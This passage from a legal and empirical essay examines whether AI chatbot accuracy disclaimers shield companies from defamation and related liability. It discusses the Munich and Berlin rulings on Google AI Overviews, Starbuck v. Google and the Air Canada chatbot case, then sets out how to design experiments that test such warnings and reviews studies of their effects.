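The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still returned a similar text. Later overviews came close to a claim-level correction by stating that the publisher was not to be confused with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and its system might generate the accusations again. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

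The order is preliminary. On 12 June 2026 Google announced that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and it described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The ruling was not yet final at that point (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). A higher court could reject the finding that the overview was Google's own statement and never consider what users know about AI.

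### A perfume case in Berlin

The Berlin case began with searches for "Duftzwillinge", or scent twins, which are cheap imitations of branded perfumes. When a user asked for imitations of a particular perfume, Google's AI listed some and linked to their sellers. A company that distributes the originals tried to stop this under trademark and unfair-competition law.

European trademark law applies only if a company uses the mark in its own commercial communication, so LG Berlin II had to decide whether users would connect the brand names with Google's own business. It held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results, in which the AI summarises content from other people's pages. The links, the preview images and the overview's position above the ordinary results make this clear. The court therefore held that Google did not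 have to distance itself from the content. The unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor are not competitors, and because Google promoted the imitations only incidentally, if at all.

The Berlin court treated users as knowing where the content of an AI summary comes from. A user can know this and still believe every word. People who read encyclopedias know that the writers are summarising other people's work, and they still trust the summary. The truth of the list of imitations had no bearing on the outcome, so the court had no need to consider whether users would doubt it. The ruling is therefore not a finding that users read AI summaries critically, although AI companies may want to cite it as one.

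German lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds "markedly different views" in them and considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI-assisted search works. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers them "not necessarily contradictory", because both courts asked how the output looks to a user. It adds that the Berlin texts largely kept to the content of the search results, while the Munich overview went beyond its sources.

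The courts did disagree about Google's control over its AI. The Munich judges reasoned that Google is responsible for the results because only Google can influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges reasoned that the results depend on what other people have published, and that Google does not steer them. This disagreement affects who is responsible for a false summary, but not whether a reader who has seen a disclaimer would believe it.

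A third German decision, by the Frankfurt Regional Court in September 2025, did concern accuracy. According to PPC Land, the court accepted in principle that an objectively incorrect AI Overview could be an unlawful obstruction, but it dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

### Why Delaware left the disclaimer for later

*Starbuck v. Google* is much closer to *Walters*. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued over 22 statements that he alleges Google's AI products made about him between August and October 2025. According to these statements, women had accused him of sexual assault, he had shot a man in the leg, and he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He alleges that these claims and the sources cited for them were invented. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

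Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google assumed for its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, but it still cited *Walters* and argued that no reasonable person could rely on the output given its accuracy warnings.

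Adams found *Walters* "inapposite", mainly because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties established what Riehl saw. In Delaware, the disclaimers were not in the complaint, and nobody had submitted them as exhibits. Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, which would have meant accepting their contents without proof, and she refused. She could not tell how prominent the disclaimer was, what it said, or how Google presented it to people looking up Starbuck, details that anyone judging a disclaimer's effect will need.

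The opinion therefore leaves open the broad reading of *Walters*, that a standing disclaimer is enough. But it shows that a company can't rely on that reading just by mentioning a disclaimer in its brief. Adams also declined to find, on so little evidence, that a reasonable person could not have taken the statements as true.

She did reject one part of the Georgia reasoning, the finding that Riehl had not believed the accusation, because it was irrelevant under Delaware law. A plaintiff in Delaware has to prove that someone receiving a false statement would understand it as defamatory, but not that anyone believed it. Google therefore could not win the case there just by showing that a disclaimer had persuaded one reader to disbelieve the answer.

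Starbuck nevertheless alleges that someone approached him in 2025 and "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, based on a Google AI tool's output. He also alleges that a woman asked him whether there really were assault allegations against him. His complaint names neither person, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them could be a problem later.

Adams treated their questions as a sign that neither had immediately dismissed what they had read. The *Walters* court saw checking as what a sensible reader would do before believing anything. Both interpretations are plausible, because people tend to check claims they take seriously. Someone who was certain that the AI had invented a criminal record would have little reason to ask about it. A reader's attempt to verify an answer is therefore weak evidence that a disclaimer protected the person the answer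 accused.

The complaint's estimate of the audience is much less reliable. It alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI he otherwise describes as fabricating information. Adams let the figure stand because, at that stage, the law required only that it be possible.

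Google also argued that its warnings were evidence against actual malice. Adams was not persuaded, again because she did not have the warnings, and because Starbuck's allegations went further than Walters's. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him, but his evidence so far is another statement by the AI. More plausibly, he alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The letters are not in the record, so it is not yet clear which false claims they identified.

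If the letters did identify the claims, a general warning would be a poor response. A company can warn that Gemini can make mistakes without knowing which ones it will make. Once the company learns that its product's answers accuse a particular man of a particular crime, it can no longer claim not to know about that mistake. The Munich court also gave weight to the publishers' complaints, and suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after such a complaint.

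In a Minnesota case, the solar installer Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of what they had read. If it can prove this, it will have shown a reader who acted on the false answer and a measurable loss, both of which were missing from *Walters*. The customers need not have been certain that the lawsuit was real, since a moderate suspicion is reason enough to choose another installer.

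### The customer who relied on Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same site where the airline said it did not give the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

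He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a business carelessly gave a customer false information and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada replied that he could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the airline's website against another, or why they should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

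Like the Munich court, the tribunal did not expect the reader to follow a link that would have exposed the mistake. But the decision does not address disclaimers, because Air Canada did not cite a warning that the chatbot could be wrong in its defense. The chatbot was also answering a question about the airline's own fares, and customers are entitled to expect an airline to be right about those. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a stranger has less reason to expect a correct answer. The decision also does not bind other courts, because it is a small-claims decision.

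A disclaimer might have helped Air Canada more than it should help a defendant in a libel case. Moffatt was both the reader and the person who lost money, so if the airline had clearly warned him to confirm fares before booking, it could have argued that he knowingly took a risk. In a libel case, a false accusation harms the person it is about, who never saw the warning and had no chance to check the answer before someone else read it. It is harder to justify making that person bear the loss on the grounds that the reader should have been more careful.

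### Data protection and legislation

European data-protection law gives individuals a claim that depends much less on readers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. These rules protect only natural persons, so the Munich publishers could not use them.

The privacy group noyb has used European data protection rules against OpenAI twice. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. In March 2025, it complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The same answer gave correct details about him, including the number of his children and his home town.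 A lawyer for noyb argued that a small disclaimer does not make it lawful to spread false information about someone.

noyb's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the answer, because a wrong date of birth is inaccurate even if every reader doubts it. OpenAI could reply that the GDPR judges accuracy in relation to the purpose of the data, and that it offers ChatGPT's output as probable text that users should check. That reply is hard to reconcile with how people use the product.

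In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took nearly the opposite view of users from Cason's. It expected them to take the output as factually accurate, including output about individuals, whether or not it was. It wanted OpenAI to tell users that the text might be made up, but it did not consider such notices enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The report is advisory, and the task force did not test its expectation about users.

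A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give. A company could not disclaim this liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. It is less clear whether the bill also covers a warning that the answer may be wrong, so a company could argue that this restriction does not apply to its accuracy disclaimer.

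California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or use an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a version of that defence, suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about what caused the harm and who else was at fault, so a company could argue that a user who ignored a clear warning was partly to blame for their own loss.

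## How to test whether a disclaimer works

To test whether a disclaimer works, a researcher has to decide what it should change, then randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without it. The answers should include true ones as well as false ones, and the researcher has to record what people do with them. The researcher should also decide in advance how small an effect would still matter, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

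### Choosing the outcome

People who ask whether a disclaimer works may have different effects in mind. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect what one believes or does.

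A disclaimer can change any one of these without changing the others. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about someone who wants to rent a flat, and it falsely answers that a previous landlord evicted them:

| What the disclaimer changes | What the landlord does |
|---|---|
| Only skepticism | Agrees that the answer might be wrong, doesn't check it, and turns the applicant down anyway |
| Only verification | Follows the disclaimer's advice to check as a matter of routine, finds nothing either way, and turns the applicant down |
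| Only reliance | Still thinks the answer is probably right and doesn't check it, but leaves it out of the decision for fear of being blamed for using a chatbot |

Checking an answer can even strengthen a false belief. If the landlord searches the web and finds a page that repeats the error, they will be more confident than before. A researcher who only counted searches would record this as a success for the disclaimer.

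Most existing experiments can't show why a disclaimer did or didn't change how much people rely on AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies of how people use these answers. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, and none examined all three. If reliance falls in such a study, the researchers usually have to infer that people became more skeptical. If it doesn't fall, they can't tell whether people missed the warning or took it seriously and relied on the answer anyway.

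The right outcome to measure depends on the purpose of the experiment. A chatbot designer mostly wants to know how much users rely on wrong answers. Someone testing Judge Cason's reasoning in *Walters* needs to measure both verification and belief, because she expected a reasonable user to check the answer before believing it. The timing of the belief measurement also matters, because Riehl began to suspect Walters before he had finished checking.

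Researchers can observe reliance and verification directly by recording what people decide and whether they open another source first. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, 77 people did tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. In the logs, the people who relied most on the chatbot often pasted in whole paragraphs. They sometimes hesitated visibly over false information, apparently out of skepticism, but accepted it anyway.

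Skepticism is harder to measure, because asking participants whether an answer might be wrong also warns them that it might be. The researcher can ask after participants have made their decision, or ask only a random subset of them and check whether the question changed their behaviour.

### Why the test needs true answers

An experiment with only false answers can't distinguish a useful warning from one that makes people distrust everything. A disclaimer telling people to ignore the answer would score best in such an experiment.

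The true and false answers should be as similar as possible, so that the effect of a difference in topic or style isn't mistaken for an effect of truth. A good method is to write two versions of each answer that differ in a single fact, and show each version to half of the participants. The facts should be ones that few participants already know. It also helps to keep false answers fairly rare, since people who come across an error in every second answer will soon become more suspicious than they would be when using a chatbot at home.

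The researcher can then measure discrimination, which is how well readers separate true answers from false ones. Suppose that readers who see no warning accept 90% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones. A general warning lowers these figures to 80% and 60%. A claim-level warning lowers them to 88% and 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader an impression of truth, which is stronger for some answers than for others. True answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, so that some false answers seem truer than some true ones. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain cutoff. If the impressions in each set follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the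 two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of true answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reader who accepts true and false answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Calculation | d′ |
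|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 70% | 1.282 − 0.524 | 0.76 |
| General warning | 80% | 60% | 0.842 − 0.253 | 0.59 |
| Claim-level warning | 88% | 40% | 1.175 − (−0.253) | 1.43 |

The general warning in this example lowered acceptance of both true and false answers by ten percentage points, so it didn't make readers any better at telling them apart. d′ fell slightly because a change from 90% to 80% is a longer distance on the bell curve than a change from 70% to 60%. I wouldn't read much into that drop, since the gap between the two percentages stayed at 20 points. The claim-level warning nearly doubled d′ because readers rejected many more false answers and hardly any more true ones.

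Suppose that a realistic mix of 1,000 answers includes 100 false ones. The general warning stops readers from accepting 10 of the false answers, but it also makes them reject 90 true ones. The claim-level warning stops them from accepting 30 false answers and makes them reject 18 true ones.

For someone a chatbot has falsely accused, the general warning is a small improvement, because it reduces the share of readers who believe the accusation from 70% to 60%. How many true answers readers reject doesn't affect that person. A court deciding a libel case would also be interested mainly in how many readers believe the false claim. A company that wants its product to be useful should pay more attention to d′.

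### Assigning people at random

Randomly assigning which users see a disclaimer makes the groups alike on average in everything else. Comparing users who noticed a disclaimer with users who didn't is less reliable, because people who notice small print are probably more careful in other ways.

Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025), in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a guide for US judges, explain the logic of comparing two groups with an example about an advertisement. If 40% of the people who see an allegedly deceptive commercial believe its claim, and 8% of those who see a version without the claim believe it, the commercial accounts for the 32-point difference. The 8% includes people who already held the belief and people who guessed. A leading question can't explain the difference either, because both groups answered the same question.

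In a disclaimer experiment, the comparison group should see the same screen with only the disclaimer removed. If the warned group also gets a different layout or a slower answer, the researcher won't know which change mattered.

Adding a third group that sees the disclaimer with its meaning reversed can help explain why a disclaimer failed. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) describes an older study in which Jacob Jacoby and George Szybillo gave a twelve-page brochure to 300 doctors and 300 pharmacists. A third of them got a version with a footnote on page three saying that the manufacturer was not connected with another company of a similar name, a third got no footnote, and a third got the footnote with the word "not" removed. The three groups' answers did not differ significantly. Beebe and colleagues infer that many readers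 probably never noticed the footnote, since reversing its meaning made no significant difference.

A chatbot experiment could do the same by replacing "ChatGPT can make mistakes" with a statement that ChatGPT has checked the answer, and telling participants the truth afterwards. If even that statement had no effect on belief, the most likely reason would be that people don't look at that part of the screen.

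Researchers should keep people who missed the disclaimer in the main analysis. Being missed is one way a disclaimer fails, and removing those people would make the warned group more attentive than the comparison group. It is more defensible to exclude people who fail a separate attention check that is the same for every group. Beebe and colleagues did this and reported similar results when they put the inattentive participants back in.

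### Why people can't say what influenced them

The easiest way to measure a disclaimer's effect is to ask people how much it influenced them. Todkar (2026) used this method in *The Transparency Trap*, collecting 378 responses from 52 people who read short passages about finance, health or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. After each passage, participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 ("No influence at all") to 5 ("Very strong influence").

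When there was no disclaimer, the only sensible rating was 1. The average was 3.12:

| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |

Participants therefore gave a nonexistent disclaimer nearly as much credit as the bold one. They may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier passage, or assumed from the question that there was one. If Todkar had tested only the bold disclaimer, its score of 3.40 out of 5 would have looked like a fairly strong effect. The comparison group shows that at most 0.28 points of that score could be due to the disclaimer, and the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant.

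The data don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". Todkar reports average trust by topic and by whether the passage contained persuasive phrases, but not by whether it had a disclaimer, which is the comparison needed to test the claim. The experiment also didn't vary whether the passages were true, so the high average trust, 3.94 out of 5, may have been justified.

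The main evidence for the subtitle is comments some participants wrote afterwards. One said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. This hypothesis would be worth testing in an experiment with true and false answers. Todkar also suggests that people have learned to ignore banners, because AI passages scored 3.11 with the top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A gap of 0.01 between two small groups doesn't support that conclusion.

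People are generally poor at reporting their own reasoning. Diamond and colleagues warn judges that survey respondents can justify a choice without being able to report what led them to it. Satisfaction is no better a measure. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people who searched with a language model enjoyed the experience more even when their decisions were less accurate. It is safer to ask both groups about the claim itself, such as how likely it is that the landlord's applicant was evicted, and compare their answers to measure the disclaimer's effect.

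### How many people the test needs

The researcher has to choose the smallest effect that would matter before deciding how many people to recruit. If participants rate the probability that a claim is true from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 4.5 points. That is small, but perhaps worth having because a line of text is very easy to display.

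For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700

The 1.96 comes from the usual rule for significance, which allows a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means that four out of five such experiments will detect a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The effect size is squared, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. With 50 people per group, an experiment has 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.56 standard deviations, or 17 points on this scale.

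Showing each person several answers gives a more precise result. But ten ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of ten people, because someone who trusts chatbots will tend to trust them every time. Todkar used a statistical model that allows for this, but the 378 ratings still came from only 52 people.

Small experiments often find that a disclaimer had "no significant effect", which doesn't show that it had no effect. Suppose that in an experiment with 50 people per group, belief is 0.10 standard deviations lower in the warned group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a reduction of 0.49 to an increase of 0.29, so the disclaimer might work well, do nothing or backfire. Todkar's comparison between the bold disclaimer and no disclaimer is similarly inconclusive. The difference of 0.28 points is about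 0.22 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that seemed worth having above, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

To show that a disclaimer has almost no effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, such as 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. The 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside that margin. If an experiment with 700 people per group found that a disclaimer reduced belief in false claims by 0.02 standard deviations, the interval would run from a reduction of 0.11 to an increase of 0.07, and the researcher could conclude that any effect was too small to matter. If the true effect is zero, an experiment needs about 760 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the test.

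Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because they can detect effects too small to matter. A company that tested a disclaimer on 50,000 users per group could easily get a significant result from an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.6 points out of 100. It could then truthfully say that the disclaimer significantly reduces belief in false answers. Setting the margin beforehand, and publishing it with the outcome and the rules for excluding participants, makes such a claim easier to recognize as misleading.

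### The reasonable reader as a norm or an average

A court might consider even a perfect experiment irrelevant, because many lawyers would say that the "reasonable reader" standard describes how people should read. On this view, a survey in which 60% of warned readers believed a false accusation would only show that 60% of them were unreasonable. Miller and Perry (2012) argue in *The Reasonable Person* that in tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, only normative definitions of the reasonable person are logically acceptable, so courts can't derive the standard from what people actually do or think.

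There is an obvious attraction to this. If most drivers looked at their phones, it wouldn't make doing so reasonable.

Trademark law takes a more empirical approach, because a company infringes a trademark if its use of the mark is likely to confuse consumers. US courts have accepted consumer surveys on this question for decades, and some have held the lack of a survey against a plaintiff, according to Diamond and colleagues. Courts have also considered whether disclaimers prevent confusion.

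The best-known court decision on whether a disclaimer works is the Second Circuit's *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Showtime/the Movie Channel Inc* (1987). Showtime, a cable television service, advertised with the slogan "SHOWTIME & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore." HBO presented a consumer study from four cities as evidence that people thought the two had merged or were working together. The trial judge allowed Showtime to keep using the slogan with a prominent disclaimer. The appeals court withdrew that permission because there was not enough evidence that the disclaimers would work. One brochure had the slogan on the back and the disclaimer on an inside panel. To try again, Showtime would have a "heavy burden" to show that its new materials significantly reduced confusion.

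On the same day, the Second Circuit decided *Charles of the Ritz Group Ltd. v. Quality King Distributors, Inc.* (1987), about a cheap perfume whose box carried the name of an expensive one. The seller lost partly because it had no empirical evidence that its disclaimer lessened confusion. In one drugstore, the box was on a shelf where a customer of average height could not read the disclaimer. In a third case that day, the court accepted a disclaimer where the confusion was minor to begin with. Mondaq's *Effective Disclaimer Required to Avoid Likelihood of Confusion* reports that the court applied the demanding rule again in 2005, to the packaging of diet meals.

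The Showtime opinion relied on research by Jacoby and Robert Raskopf, who had recommended that courts use empirical studies whenever they consider a disclaimer. Their evidence was a survey of 1,471 people about unlicensed American football jerseys, some of which had a label stating that the National Football League had not authorised them. The share who thought that the manufacturer needed permission was 58% among people who saw a jersey without the label and 59.1% among those who saw one with it.

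The question behind this apparent complete failure was flawed. It was about whether the company had to get permission ("have to get authorization", as quoted by Beebe and colleagues). Someone who understood the label perfectly could still answer yes, meaning that the company should have got permission and didn't. The survey may therefore have underestimated disclaimers, though it did more than any other to convince judges that they don't work.

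Beebe and colleagues asked better questions. In two experiments, 800 people looked at an online shop selling a T-shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. They counted as confused if they thought that the university had made, sponsored or approved the shirt, or was affiliated with it:

| What participants saw | Confused, first experiment | Confused, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 71% | 73% |
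| Fine-print disclaimer | 29% | 28% |
| Bold, highlighted disclaimer | not tested | 36% |
| Fine print, then a statement to confirm by ticking a box | not tested | 9% |
| Fine print, then a statement to type out | 8% | 3% |

So disclaimers can have a large effect, even in fine print, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from a chatbot's disclaimer. The fine print directly answered the survey's later question by stating that the seller was not affiliated with or sponsored by Notre Dame. A chatbot's equivalent would be a note that this particular man has not been accused of embezzlement. The experiment doesn't show that bold type is worse, because the bold version was worded differently and stated only that the seller used the logo without permission. Beebe and colleagues also note that people might start ticking the box without reading it if many shops had one, which the experiments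 didn't test.

A court needs to know two separate results: how much a disclaimer reduces false belief, and how much false belief remains. Even a disclaimer that removes more than half of the confusion might not prevent a finding of infringement, because courts usually find infringement when 20% to 30% of consumers are confused.

The trademark cases apply only partly to libel. The Second Circuit put the burden on Showtime because HBO had already proved that the slogan was confusing, and because HBO would otherwise have had to prove that each new disclaimer Showtime thought of didn't work. A libel plaintiff, however, has to prove that the statement has a defamatory meaning in the first place. A court could reasonably borrow part of the rule and, once a plaintiff shows that readers would take the answer as fact without the disclaimer, require a company that relies on the disclaimer to produce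 evidence that it changes how readers take the answer. No court in the cases discussed so far has required that of an AI company.

The National Communication Association's *Should the Courts More Frequently Use Public Opinion Polls in Defamation Cases?* (2018) summarises an article by Eric Robinson, who found eight defamation trials that had used polls. Courts accepted the polls that parties offered in all but one case. In one trial, a lawyer for Frank Sinatra sued over the headline "Sinatra's Mouthpiece", and the poll asked people to judge the character of someone described as "John Doe's Mouthpiece" or "John Doe's Spokesman". Robinson argues that without polls, judges rely on their own intuitions about what the public thinks. He acknowledges that the answers depend on how pollsters frame the questions and whom they ask.

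Another view places reasonableness between how people ought to behave and how they behave on average. Tobia (2018) argues that the concept is partly statistical and partly prescriptive, and cites experiments on how ordinary people use it. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) also describes it as an intermediate standard. That seems right for readers. Judges decide how carefully someone ought to read, but what a sentence conveys to people who read that carefully is largely an empirical question. A survey can measure how many readers check a chatbot's answer and what the rest believe, but it can't establish whether readers have a duty to check.

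Cason's sentence about what a reasonable user "would" have believed seems to be a prediction. If so, evidence about users could contradict it. If it was a norm, a survey could still show how many people don't meet it, and therefore how often the person accused would be harmed.

### A survey to test the *Walters* assumption

Riehl saw both the line under the text box and ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link. A survey has to separate the two, because the broad reading of the ruling treats the line as sufficient and the narrow reading does not. Five groups would be enough:

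| Version of the conversation | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Accusation, no warnings | How many people take the answer as fact to begin with |
| Accusation, with the line under the text box | Whether the standing disclaimer is enough by itself |
| Accusation, after the chatbot states that it can't open the link | Whether that reply is enough by itself |
| Accusation, with both | Roughly what Riehl saw |
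| No accusation, no warnings | How many people report an accusation because they are guessing |

The participants should be people who use chatbots to look things up, recruited without any mention of accuracy. Cason's reader also knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, so the researcher should ask participants whether they have had similar experiences. This question should preferably go in a separate questionnaire some days before the test, so that it doesn't act as a warning. If enough participants have had such experiences, the researcher can report their results separately.

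The person in the answer should be fictional, to avoid spreading a new libel and ensure that nobody has heard of him. Participants could act as a small charity choosing a treasurer, using a chatbot's answers about several candidates. Most of the answers would be harmless, but one would state that a candidate has been accused of embezzling from his last employer. Participants would have access to a search page, and the software would record whether they used it before choosing. This tests the prediction that a reasonable user tries to verify the claim first.

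After the choice, participants would describe in their own words what the answer told them about the candidate. They would then choose whether it was reporting something that had happened, making a guess or telling an invented story, options that follow the Georgia test for defamatory meaning. The options would appear in random order and include "don't know". Participants would give a probability that the accusation was real only after answering these questions. If many people chose "reporting something that had happened" but put the probability at 20%, the survey would support Volokh's view that a doubtful accusation can still convey a fact, and a court would have to decide which of the two responses counts.

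With 700 people in each group, the survey could detect a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points when about half of the participants take the answer as fact. Suppose that 60% take it as fact without any warning, 55% with the line under the text box, and 12% after the reply about the link. The broad reading would then be wrong about most readers, but Cason's conclusion about Riehl might still be correct. If the line alone lowered the figure to 10%, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's argument, which the company made without evidence.

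The 20% to 30% range from trademark cases is one possible benchmark for how low the figure has to be. A lower one might be appropriate because, according to the National Communication Association, a statement can be defamatory if it damages someone in the eyes of an "important and respectable part of the community", which need not be a majority.

A defendant's lawyer could point out weaknesses in the survey. Participants know that they are in a study, and they lose nothing if they choose the wrong imaginary treasurer. The survey would also need to reproduce the wording and layout that users saw at the time, since a disclaimer from 2026 is poor evidence about a conversation in 2023. Because the candidates are fictional, the survey can't reproduce how a reader would judge a claim about a friend of more than ten years, whose job and habits the reader knows. The results would therefore apply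 best to accusations against strangers, where readers have little besides the disclaimer to make them doubt the answer.

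## What experiments on general warnings found

Researchers have tested general warnings on trivia, economics, medical cases, exam questions and personal quarrels. None of these experiments tested a false accusation against a named person. In one experiment, a warning clearly helped people recognise false answers. Most of the others found no clear effect, though many were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

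### False answers under the notice that Riehl saw

The experiment in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the situation in *Walters*. Its warning, "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", was almost word for word the line under Riehl's text box. The researchers based it on ChatGPT's interface in September 2023 and attached it to every answer the warned group read.

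The researchers had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions. One was correct, one contained subtle fabrications and one contained conspicuous ones. In one set, the subtle version changed the colour white to a "pale violet hue", while the conspicuous version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies. The 419 participants, all in the US, each read 18 answers, six of each kind. They could click to like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

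| Kind of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Rated inaccurate, no warning | Rated inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Conspicuously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warned group rated both kinds of false answer significantly lower and the correct answers about the same. So the warning improved discrimination, which many people would not expect of a notice that is identical on every answer. The drops are about 0.22 and 0.30 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that seemed worth having in the last section. (These are standard deviations of each person's average over six answers. Ratings of a single answer vary more, so the effect on one answer would be smaller by this measure.)

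This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side of the argument, but the conditions were favourable to the warning. The researchers asked about accuracy after every answer, with the warning in view, and two thirds of the answers were false. The repeated questions may have given the warned group a reason to use the warning. A landlord reading a chatbot's answer about a tenant would not be asked to rate its accuracy.

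Even under these conditions, warned readers did not mark 68% of the subtly false answers and 43% of the conspicuously false ones as inaccurate, although some chose "unsure". The warning also had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared false answers, but participants shared only about one false answer in eight, so the warning had little room to reduce sharing. Sharing matters in a libel case because each new reader can think worse of the person accused.

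### Two tests of ChatGPT's current notice

The newer notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", did worse in two experiments. In the first, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each designed to include signs of two conditions, and asked them to choose between the two. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the condition they hadn't chosen, and could switch their answer. One group saw the notice prominently with the feedback.

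Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues write in one place that the warning did not alter how often students took the advice, and in another that it did not significantly increase how often they did. The second wording is accurate but confusing, since a warning is meant to make people follow bad advice less.

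The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no effect. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32%, so the notice could have about halved or doubled how often students deferred to ChatGPT.

The students were also unusually hard to persuade. They moved half as far towards ChatGPT's view as people in earlier experiments on advice, who moved 30% of the way towards their adviser's view on average. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The notice may still have made students think. Of those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, against 51% of the others, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059).

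The cases were ambiguous, so ChatGPT's advice wasn't clearly false and a student who switched hadn't clearly made a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how much students deferred to ChatGPT, which is only part of what a court would want to know.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice on a text that really was misleading. They used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In their first experiment, they randomly divided 603 US adults into six groups:

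| Article | Stated author | Message about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a radio host | – | None |
| Trickle-down economics | A human | None |
| Trickle-down economics | ChatGPT | None |
| Trickle-down economics | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's notice, after the article |
| Trickle-down economics | ChatGPT | A 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false, before the article |
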